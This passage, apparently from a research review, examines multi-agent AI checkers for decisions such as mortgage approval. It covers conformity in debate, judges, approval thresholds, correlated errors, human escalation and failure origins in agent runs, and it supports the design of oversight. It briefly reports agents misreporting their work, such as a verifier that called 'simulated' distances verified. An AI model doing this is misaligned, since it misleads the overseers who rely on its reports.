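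Agents in a debate sometimes converge through persuasion and sometimes through conformity, where an agent adopts an answer because others gave it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors unanimously gave a wrong answer to see whether a volunteer would go along. After an agent completed a factual statement correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%.

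Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model first has to identify Spain, a word that appeared nowhere in the transcript. They tested whether "Spain" was still detectable inside the model after the peers answered "Rome" and the agent gave in. Such intermediate answers were usually detectable in Qwen3.5-4B. The signal was much weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, and almost absent in Llama until the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. An agent's final vote can therefore omit information that its first vote contained, which is a reason to record both.

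Confident explanations make models more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, and showed models a peer's wrong answer with or without a plausible argument for it. The argument raised GPT-4o's adoption of the wrong answer from 64% to 87%. The newer models were harder to mislead, but the argument still raised adoption from 20% to 37% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% in Qwen3-Plus.

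### Measures against conformity

The simplest measure is to have every checker answer before it sees the others' verdicts. Ni and Zou provide indirect support. When they replaced Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer with a note that it had submitted one, the rate at which it gave in rose from 8% to 89%. Seeing its earlier answer evidently helped this model stick to it, which could also make it stick to a mistake. The effect may not be as large in other models.

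Another approach is to hide who gave which answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, showed each agent its own answer and its peer's without labelling which was which. When agents disagreed on medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% with labels, compared with 51% and 49% without them. Removing the labels also made agents switch from correct to wrong answers 64% less often, and from wrong to correct only 15% less often. These results are promising, but they describe how agents revise their answers, and the earlier experiments show that better revisions need not produce a better vote.

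Simply discouraging conformity seems less useful. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to switch and instructed them to judge independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The same approach raised accuracy by 14.6 points among agents that were initially right and at high risk of switching, but the researchers selected those agents using the answer key, which isn't available when a real decision has to be made.

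Another option is to limit what agents see. In the Ringelmann study, agreement depended mainly on the number of peers each agent saw multiplied by the number of rounds. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, for example, seeing two peers for six rounds led to about as much agreement as seeing four peers for three rounds. Showing each checker fewer peers will therefore do little to reduce agreement if the debate runs longer. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead trained a system to choose which peers each model sees in each round. They report higher accuracy with fewer tokens on mathematics and question-answering tasks.

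Varying the order of speaking has less support. Hao and colleagues found that the order of peers had little effect on GPT-4o's answers to GPQA questions. Many debates have no speaking order anyway, because all agents reply at the same time.

The evidence on assigning a dissenter is indirect. Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's final answer was correct 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone dissenter therefore changed few answers even when it was right. A checker told always to object will often be wrong, and the aggressive reviewers in *MARS* sometimes caused the system to change correct answers.

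### A judge that examines the disagreement

A judge can act on a lone dissenter's argument even if the majority remains unpersuaded. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge called AgentAuditor that focuses on the points where agents' reasoning diverges.

The system first splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings. The shared steps form the trunk of a tree, which branches where the agents differ. At each fork, the judge reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the best facts and logic and the closest fit to the question's conditions. If the judge is unsure, it keeps several branches open and compares the complete arguments at the end. For the mortgage, the checkers might agree on the applicant's basic salary but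 differ when they add the overtime, so the judge would examine that addition instead of rereading three full reports.

An ordinary judge may favour the more popular answer. To counter this, Yang and colleagues trained a judge on past cases in which the majority was wrong and at least one agent was right. It scored between 1 and 2.5 points higher on mathematics problems than a more standard method.

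They tested the judge on the output of five multi-agent systems, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one of general knowledge, the judge was 2.7 to 3.6 points more accurate than a majority vote, and 1.5 to 2.2 points more accurate than an ordinary judge that read all the reasoning. It also used 45% fewer tokens than the ordinary judge, not counting the tokens used by the agents. The next table covers GSM8K (school mathematics) and AMC (competition problems), and separates cases where the majority was right from those where only a minority was.

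| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary judge | 89.6% | 6.7% (probably a misprint) | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Judge that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

According to the paper's text, AgentAuditor scores roughly nine points higher than the ordinary judge on both sets of minority cases, so the 6.7% should probably read 56.7%. The AMC results may come from as few as 55 minority cases, since every percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/55.

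By these figures, AgentAuditor loses 2.7% of the GSM8K cases that the majority gets right and recovers 65.4% of those that only a minority gets right. It therefore beats voting if there is at least one case where only a minority is right for every 24 where the majority is. On AMC, it needs about one for every ten. Cases where only a minority is right are probably rarer with better checkers. On GSM8K, the gain over voting was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model, Llama 3B, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen 7B. With stronger models, a judge may have even fewer majority errors to correct, unless the models often split on hard cases.

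A judge that only chooses between the checkers' answers can't help when they all give the same wrong one. Debate makes this more common. On GSM-Hard, the thirty Qwen agents were unanimously wrong on 26% of questions after debate and 3% after self-correction. A lender that wants a judge should therefore try giving it the answers the checkers gave before any debate. The judge would also be needed only when the checkers disagree, which the five GPT-4o agents did on 21% of questions.

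## How many checkers must approve before a decision goes ahead?

Most of the panels described so far decided by majority vote. A lender with five checkers could instead release a loan on a single approval, or require all five. Asking for more approvals lets fewer bad loans through but blocks more good ones. The best number depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how many of the proposals are bad, and how often the checkers make the same mistakes.

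### One approval or all of them

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising fallible people who screen projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so an inventor turned down by one company can try another.

Suppose each checker approves 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, independently of the others. If two checkers must both approve (a hierarchy), they pass 64% of good proposals and 6% of bad ones. If approval from either one is enough (a polyarchy), they pass 96% of good proposals and 44% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a polyarchy always accepts more of both kinds, so it does better relative to a hierarchy as the share of good proposals rises.

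*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies the rules in between. Under a k-of-n rule, all n members of a committee evaluate each project, and the committee accepts it if at least k approve. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as an n-of-n committee, but it can need fewer checks because it stops at the first rejection. With five of the checkers above, a hierarchy makes an average of 3.4 checks on a good proposal and 1.3 on a bad one, while a committee always makes five. The hierarchy takes longer, since each checker has to wait for the one before.

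### Weighing the two errors

To choose k, a lender needs to say how much a false acceptance matters compared with a false rejection. Li and Hai express this as a single number:

κ = (share of proposals that are bad × cost of a false acceptance) / (share that are good × cost of a false rejection)

If one proposal in ten is bad and a false acceptance costs nine times as much as a false rejection, κ is 1. If it costs ninety times as much, κ is 10. The loss from a rule is then

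loss = false rejection rate + κ × false acceptance rate

The first rate is a share of the good proposals, and the second is a share of the bad ones. Blocking everything always gives a loss of 1.

The next table applies this to five independent checkers that each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. For example, the probability that at least four of them approve a good proposal is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 73.7%, so a rule requiring four approvals blocks 26.3% of good proposals.

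| Approvals required | False rejection | False acceptance | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 76.3% | 0.76 | 7.63 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% | **0.16** | 1.09 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | **0.42** |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When κ rises from 1 to 10, the best rule changes from requiring three approvals to requiring four. At κ = 10, majority voting is worse than blocking everything.

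Raising the requirement from three approvals to four affects only the proposals that get exactly three. These make up 20.5% of good proposals and 8.8% of bad ones, a ratio of 2.3, so blocking them is worthwhile when κ is above 2.3. For proposals with exactly four approvals the ratio is 28, so requiring all five is worthwhile only when κ is above 28.

Sah and Stiglitz derive some general results for independent checkers. A committee should require more approvals when the mix of proposals is worse. Majority rule is best when checkers are equally prone to both errors and κ is 1. When a committee grows, the best number of approvals also grows, but by less than the number of new checkers. A lender that goes from five checkers to nine should therefore raise its requirement by fewer than four approvals.

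### Why unanimity protects less when errors are shared

Independence makes unanimity look extremely safe. A bad proposal has to mislead five checkers separately, which happens about once in a thousand times (0.25⁵).

The one-factor model shows how much shared errors change this. In this model, each case has a hidden difficulty that affects every checker. The table below uses the same approval rates but a latent correlation of 0.6, a typical value in Li and Hai's measurements.

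| Approvals required | False rejection | False acceptance | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 52.5% | 0.56 | 5.29 |
| 3 | 16.0% | 21.2% | **0.37** | 2.28 |
| 4 | 26.7% | 12.3% | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 5.4% | 0.50 | **0.99** |

False acceptance under unanimity is now 5.4%, more than fifty times the rate for independent checkers. Li and Hai prove that this rate always rises with correlation. As the correlation approaches 1, every k-of-n rule behaves like a single checker, because the checkers all vote the same way.

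Yet unanimity is now also the best rule when κ is 10. It protects less than before, but so do four approvals, by a wide margin. In this example, requiring all five approvals is worthwhile when κ is above 2.7, compared with 28 for independent checkers. But the benefit is tiny, because the loss of 0.99 is almost the same as the loss from blocking everything. A panel that shares errors to this extent is of little use when κ is 10. Adding members can't solve the problem, because majority voting's error rate can't fall below a certain limit, however large the panel is.

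### When five approvals are weaker evidence than four

Checkers may share errors mainly on bad proposals. Suppose that errors on good mortgage files remain independent, but one bad file in ten contains a forgery that fools every checker. If each checker independently approves one in six of the other bad files, it still approves 25% of bad files overall.

All five checkers now approve 32.8% of good files and 10.0% of bad ones, so unanimous approval is only 3.3 times as likely for a good file as for a bad one. Exactly four checkers approve 41.0% of good files and 0.3% of bad ones, a ratio of about 140. Four approvals are better evidence than five because the single objection shows that the file doesn't contain one of the forgeries. If a tenth of all files are bad, 3.3% of the unanimously approved files are bad, compared with less than 0.1% of those with exactly four approvals.

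Li and Hai show that the same thing can happen in the one-factor model when the correlation is higher on bad cases than on good ones. In their example with nine checkers, nine approvals are weaker evidence than eight. But when they tested open-weight models from different families, the two correlations were close on average, at about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. Some pairs of models did share errors more on bad cases, especially when checking facts or rejecting popular misconceptions. A lender would have to measure both correlations for its own checkers before treating unanimity as a warning.

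### Choosing a rule from measured votes

Li and Hai tested whether measurements of this kind lead to better rules. They used 20 open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters, and eight models that they accessed through companies' interfaces, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to approve or reject items in four tasks:

- 400 claims, each with evidence that supported or refuted it;
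- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error;
- 357 short programs, 157 with a planted bug that made them fail a test;
- 400 answers to questions, some true and some popular misconceptions.

Each model judged every item four times, once at a temperature of zero and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. When Li and Hai sampled one model repeatedly, the latent correlation between its votes had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84.

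They used half of the items to estimate how often each model approved good and bad cases and how strongly each pair's errors were correlated. They used these estimates to simulate panels of three to nine members and predict the loss for every possible k, with κ between 0.25 and 4. They then compared the predictions with the actual votes on the other half. The predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in losses across panels and rules, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independent errors.

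| How the rule was chosen | Loss on new items (blocking everything = 100) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60.25 |
| Lowest predicted loss, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Lowest predicted loss, with measured correlations | 50.77 |

The last method reduced the loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting. About four fifths of this came from choosing k according to the error costs and the models' approval rates, and the rest came from modelling the correlations. A lender could therefore get most of the benefit without measuring correlations, by counting how often each checker approves known good and bad files and deciding what each kind of error costs.

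The improvement depended on having different models. It was only 2% for panels of three samples of one model, where the votes rarely differ and the choice of k hardly matters, compared with about 20% for the other panels.

Even the best rules left a large loss. A lender that ignored the checkers, approving everything when κ was below 1 and blocking everything otherwise, would have lost 75 on average. Many of the models were small, and all had to answer in one word. When Li and Hai let the models reason first, the correlation on bad cases fell in the open-weight models. In the eight other models, it went from 0.90 to 0.84 for checking facts and from 0.78 to 0.76 for misconceptions, but chance could explain these differences. These estimates come from very few pairs of models, but they don't suggest that stronger models or longer reasoning remove shared errors.

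### Two approvals or three for a mathematical proof

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared voting rules on a harder task. Three inexpensive models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, judged 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems, with a correct solution for reference. Human experts had passed 341 of them. The error counts in the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

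| Rule | Bad proofs approved (of 659) | Good proofs blocked (of 341) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 63 | 64 |
| At least two of three approve | 107 | 30 |
| All three approve | 45 | 76 |

Requiring three approvals instead of two prevented 62 false acceptances and caused 46 false rejections. Unanimity was therefore better for this set of proofs even if the two errors were equally bad, although the difference in overall accuracy could have been due to chance. Grayzel predicted that unanimity would have the highest accuracy on 600 proofs set aside to test this, but it tied with the other rules. However, it again approved fewer bad proofs.

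If the three models had erred independently, all three would have approved only about three of the bad proofs, not 45. Some of the 45 may be borderline cases, because the experts could give partial credit and the models mostly could not. Still, the experts had failed one in seven of the proofs that all three models approved.

Checkers that approve too readily need a stricter approval rule. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that majority voting among its AI validators caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Letting a minority block an output raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid outputs. Even then, more than two thirds of invalid outputs got through, so changing the threshold did not make up for the validators' bias toward approval.

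### Irreversible, urgent and appealable decisions

Li and Hai prove that the best number of approvals to require never falls when κ rises, regardless of how the checkers' errors are correlated. Applying this result to a particular kind of decision also requires inferring how that kind of decision changes the costs. None of their four tasks involved an irreversible action, a deadline or an appeal.

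False acceptance is more harmful when an action can't be undone, such as deleting a customer database. This raises κ and favours requiring more approvals. But Li and Hai tested values of κ only up to 4, and in the example with shared errors, even unanimity was barely worthwhile at κ = 10. When a false acceptance would do great harm, it is therefore probably better to give a checker an independent source of evidence, or to involve a person, than to require more approvals from similar models. Requiring unanimity also lets any one faulty or manipulated checker block the action.

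*Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approvals in AI workflows, takes a similar approach to deciding when software may skip human review. A rule that allows skipping must state which cases it covers, which failures its checks don't look for, and how to reverse the action. A record of AI and human reviewers agreeing is not enough. Because the rule must state how to reverse the action, an irreversible action would always go to a person.

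Rejections can be irreversible too. A buyer whose mortgage the panel wrongly blocks may lose the house to someone else before the lender corrects the mistake. This makes a false rejection more harmful, so κ falls and the lender should require fewer approvals.

Urgency has a similar effect if waiting increases the harm of wrongly blocking an action. When a worker proposes to freeze an account that someone seems to be emptying, one approval might reasonably be enough, particularly if the bank can unfreeze the account an hour later. An urgent request to send money abroad is different, because acting quickly doesn't reduce the loss if the recipient is a fraudster. In Sah and Stiglitz's theoretical analysis, if delay costs money in proportion to the number of steps, a committee whose members work simultaneously has the lowest delay cost and a chain in which everyone must approve has the highest.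 An urgent decision that needs several approvals should therefore get them in parallel.

Appeals reduce the harm from one of the two errors, depending on who can appeal. A loan applicant can contest a wrongly blocked loan, so appeals reduce the harm from false rejection. If they remove 60% of that harm, a κ of 1 becomes 2.5, and the best rule for the five independent checkers above moves from three approvals to four. In content moderation, a user can appeal if a panel wrongly approves deleting their post, so appeals reduce the harm from false acceptance and favour requiring fewer approvals. Both conclusions assume that people do appeal and that the appeal corrects the mistake.

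### Sending disagreements to a person

A k-of-n rule approves or blocks every case. A lender could instead let the panel decide when its members agree and send the other cases to a human. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) measured how well disagreement identifies errors. For each of 1,189 events, such as a team winning a title, three models read the same search results, decided whether the event had happened and stated their confidence. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in some parts of the paper and GPT-4o in others.

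*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that the threshold for escalating cases should depend on the cost of a wrong verdict relative to the cost of escalating. If human reviewers were always right, review would be worthwhile whenever the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeded the cost of a review. The last column applies this rule to Kota's results.

| Models' answers | Questions | Wrong | Error rate | Review pays if an error costs more than |
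|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two against one | 211 | 89 | 42% | 2.4 reviews |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 102 | 25% | 4.1 reviews |
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 12 | 2% | 47 reviews |

When the models split, the majority was right only slightly more than half the time, so disagreement was a useful sign that an answer needed review. But sending only the split votes to people would have missed 114 of the 203 errors, because all three models had agreed on the wrong answer. Also sending the less confident unanimous answers would have missed only 12, but people would have had to review 53% of the questions. Kota chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions, so it might work less well on new ones.

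In one agreed error, all three models concluded that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live*. He had, but none of the ten search results mentioned it. A human reviewer could have corrected the answer with one more search, but a system that escalates only disagreements would not have sent it to one. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used AI agents to look for security flaws in software, reports a more extreme case in which more than 80 agents endorsed a flaw that did not exist. A single practical test disproved it.

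Larger panels disagree more often, so a lender has to decide how much disagreement justifies a review. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) reports a test in which seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2.6, judged 3,241 programs without running them. The models were unanimous on only 950. A person reviewing every disagreement would have had to check 71% of the programs. Reviewing only the four-to-three votes would have cut that to 16%, but those votes included only 199 of the panel's 569 errors.

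Shu tried settling those close votes with an automatic test instead of a person. The test ran each program on about a fifth of its official test cases. Overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. The best of the seven models was right 87.2% of the time on its own, so the lender in this position would do better to replace the panel with its best model than to improve how the panel handles close votes, unless a rule required it to keep several checkers.

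In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) looked for warning signs in cases where checkers agree. Their risk score rises when the panel's overall preference is weak, when a checker's confidence differs from what the others' answers would predict, and when verdicts shift after changes such as reversing the order of the answers. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, the panel's majority was wrong 23.0% of the time. In the half of the cases with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong in 6.2%, compared with 7.9% when the best of four simpler scores was used instead. The method needs no known answers, which makes it practical for a lender with few labelled files. But it relies on signs of doubt or inconsistency, so a forgery that every checker accepts with confidence, however the lender words the question, would still receive a low risk score.

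## Which pattern suits which kind of decision?

Three agents can examine a mortgage applicant's income, credit history and property at the same time, because none needs the others' results. Repairing a failed server is harder to divide among agents, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Largely because of this difference, the same arrangement of agents can nearly double the success rate on one task and halve it on another.

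### Work that splits up and work that doesn't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements on six sets of tasks. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the revised version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements had the same computing budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a team could not score higher just by reasoning for longer.

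The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements. The independent agents did not vote, and some of their scores are approximate because the paper reports them only as percentage changes.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
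| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

The paper's best-known figures, +80.8% and −70.0%, are relative changes. The coordinator raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, and independent agents lowered success on planning from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all tasks and multi-agent arrangements was −0.3%.

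Records of the runs suggest why. A single agent studying a merger searched the news and then the company's filings, and covered neither in depth. Separate agents under a coordinator studied the news, the filings and the effect on operations. An agent making a stone wall in Minecraft, however, only has to look up the recipe, move the stones and craft the wall. The teams gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, and used their budget on messages about things every agent could already see.

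These agents were doing the work, not checking someone else's, so the results apply to checkers only by analogy. Splitting also has a risk that the scores don't show. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that analyse the same company, one assuming that its financial year ends in December and the other in March. The agent that combines their answers sees conflicting numbers but not the assumptions behind them.

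Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason. Their fitted curve predicts about 157 rounds of reasoning for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. But the limit on team size may depend on how agents communicate. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents with a design in which agents post findings to a shared store and never wait for one another. In web research with the model Qwen3.5-9B, the share of correct answers that relied on a document only another agent had opened rose from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight.

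### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, which is that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks and do harm above that. The rule comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the results that predicts success from properties of the model, the task and the team. In simplified form, the part that depends on the number of agents n is

0.040 × log(1 + n) − 0.236 × P × log(1 + n)

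where P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations from the average. The two terms cancel when P is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficient were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient also loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. A different finding, that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, remains significant in that analysis.

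Two rows of the table don't fit the rule either. Agents that debated scored 66.4% on office work, more than the single agent's 62.9%, although the rule predicts a loss. On command-line tasks, where the rule predicts a gain, the coordinator made results worse. The rule did better in a separate check of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It correctly predicted in 15 of them whether the best multi-agent arrangement would beat the single agent, but each combination had only 20 tasks.

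Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Six smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each worked either alone or as a team of three agents. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it did worse by an average of 28 percentage points. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, it did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

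A design flaw may explain part of the loss. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. No agent could veto a change, and the team made about as many wrongful changes to the database as the single agent did. The experiment is therefore evidence against dividing one conversation among several agents, but it did not test whether a checker with a veto would have helped.

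### Errors within a run and errors in the result

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, agents that debate 7.8 times, and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens the agents produce, of how much extra work coordination failures cause during a run. They can't be ratios of final failure rates, because single agents failed 54.5% of the tasks in the table on average, and no system could fail twice as often as that.

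The paper compares final results by dividing a team's failure rate by a single agent's, and gets ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for agents with a coordinator. The coordinator prevented most of the extra failures that came from using several agents, but on average these teams did no better than one agent working alone.

Checking reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7% in the arrangements where agents reviewed one another's work, while errors rose by 4.6% among independent agents. A run can contain fewer false statements and still fail, for instance because the team uses up its budget. A regulator should therefore not take 17.2 as an estimate of how many more bad loans a lender would approve without a coordinator.

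### Can an equation choose the arrangement?

The regression picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's capability. However, the regression explains only 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373).

Both figures can be true, because choosing an arrangement only requires ranking the scores correctly. If the coordinator will score 63% and the single agent 35%, an equation that predicts 50% and 30% still leads to the right choice. But a lender that used it to estimate how many files the system will get wrong would be badly misled.

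The 87% also applies only to familiar kinds of task. The configurations held back for testing came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, and the equation had trouble predicting success rates on a benchmark that was not used to fit it. The fit weakened as the variety of tasks grew. An earlier version of the paper, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, had a higher R² of 0.513. Kim and colleagues presented that version on Google's research site in January 2026 and described the 87% as success on "unseen tasks", which is broader than the revised paper's wording.

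A version of the equation that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R² of 0.360, almost as high as the full version with 20 coefficients. None of the benchmarks involved approving loans, so a lender would learn less from the equation than from running a single agent on its own files and looking at whether the work divides into parts.

### Voting or consensus?

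*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best way for agents to reach a decision depends on the task. Three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert personas discussed questions from six datasets. Under voting, they talked for three rounds, then chose among the proposed answers. Under consensus, they revised an answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. The table shows the average score for each method.

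| Dataset | Single agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

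Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2 points on average, and consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8. But nearly all of voting's lead comes from reading comprehension and murder mysteries, and the methods tied on StrategyQA. On MMLU and GPQA, consensus led by less than the usual variation between runs. Consensus also took an average of 1.42 rounds of discussion and voting 3.38, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

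The reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer. On these, consensus did better than voting, and stricter consensus did better still. A mortgage file with a missing payslip is similar, so requiring agreement might stop a panel from making up the applicant's income.

Every method in this study involved discussion, so the study doesn't show how a vote without discussion would have compared. It does support having each agent draft its own solution before the discussion, which improved performance by up to 3.3%.

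The kind of task also affects how many copies of a model are useful. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of copies of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Accuracy on reasoning subjects fell sharply once a team grew beyond its best size, while accuracy on knowledge subjects held up better as agents were added. All the models in these two comparisons date from 2024, so the results need repeating on current ones.

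### Sending each case to one checker

A lender could also use a coordinator to choose a single checker for each file. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, argue that this is worthwhile only if the agents differ in performance or cost. They measure the potential benefit as

appropriateness = C_max / C_rand

where C_max is the accuracy if every case goes to the agent that is best at that kind of case, and C_rand is the accuracy if the coordinator picks agents at random.

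Suppose half of the files come from salaried applicants and half from self-employed ones. Checker A is right on 95% of the salaried files and 70% of the self-employed ones, and checker B is right on 75% of the salaried files and 90% of the self-employed ones. Sending each file to the better checker gives an accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 82.5% for random choice, a ratio of 1.12. Now suppose A is right on 95% and 90%, and B on 75% and 70%. The ratio is again 1.12, but the lender can reach 92.5% by giving every file to A. A high ratio doesn't show that the lender needs a coordinator. To find out whether it does, the lender has to compare C_max with the accuracy of its best single checker.

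Bhatt and colleagues divide an agent's expected accuracy by its price, so a slightly weaker checker may be preferable if it is much cheaper. A coordinator can also apply fixed constraints, such as sending every high-risk case to a person. Their argument is about choosing one agent, but voting among equally good and equally expensive checkers can still improve accuracy if they err on different files.

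### Where long runs go wrong

An agent that works through dozens of steps can make a mistake early and build on it for the rest of the run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for where the error began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research, files or code. Claude, an AI model, read the full record of each run and filled in a form with 38 fields.

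In the question-answering runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and another 67% of the run passed before it became visible. Wrong decisions made despite adequate information accounted for 42% of all the errors, and invented facts or results for 26%. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

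Noticing a problem was not enough either. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

The annotator also judged which controls would have detected each error and could have acted on it. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | Runs it would have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct control |
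|---|---|---|
| Separate judge that reads the evidence the worker ignored | 70 | 11 |
| Goal and limits of the task fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping runs that have stalled | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Automatic tests | 20 | 8 |

Recording sources was the most direct control mainly when the error was an invented fact. In 13 runs the error was present from the start, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task. A checker that sees only that version can approve a correct answer to the wrong question, so it needs the original request. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent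 would have repeated the error.

Wang and colleagues didn't test any of these controls. No person repeated the annotation either, although in 59% of the runs with a human label, the annotated origin was within one step of that label. All the runs had failed, so the study can't show how often a judge would have interrupted a good run. It does suggest that a checker should read the original evidence early, not just the worker's final summary.

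### Medical diagnosis

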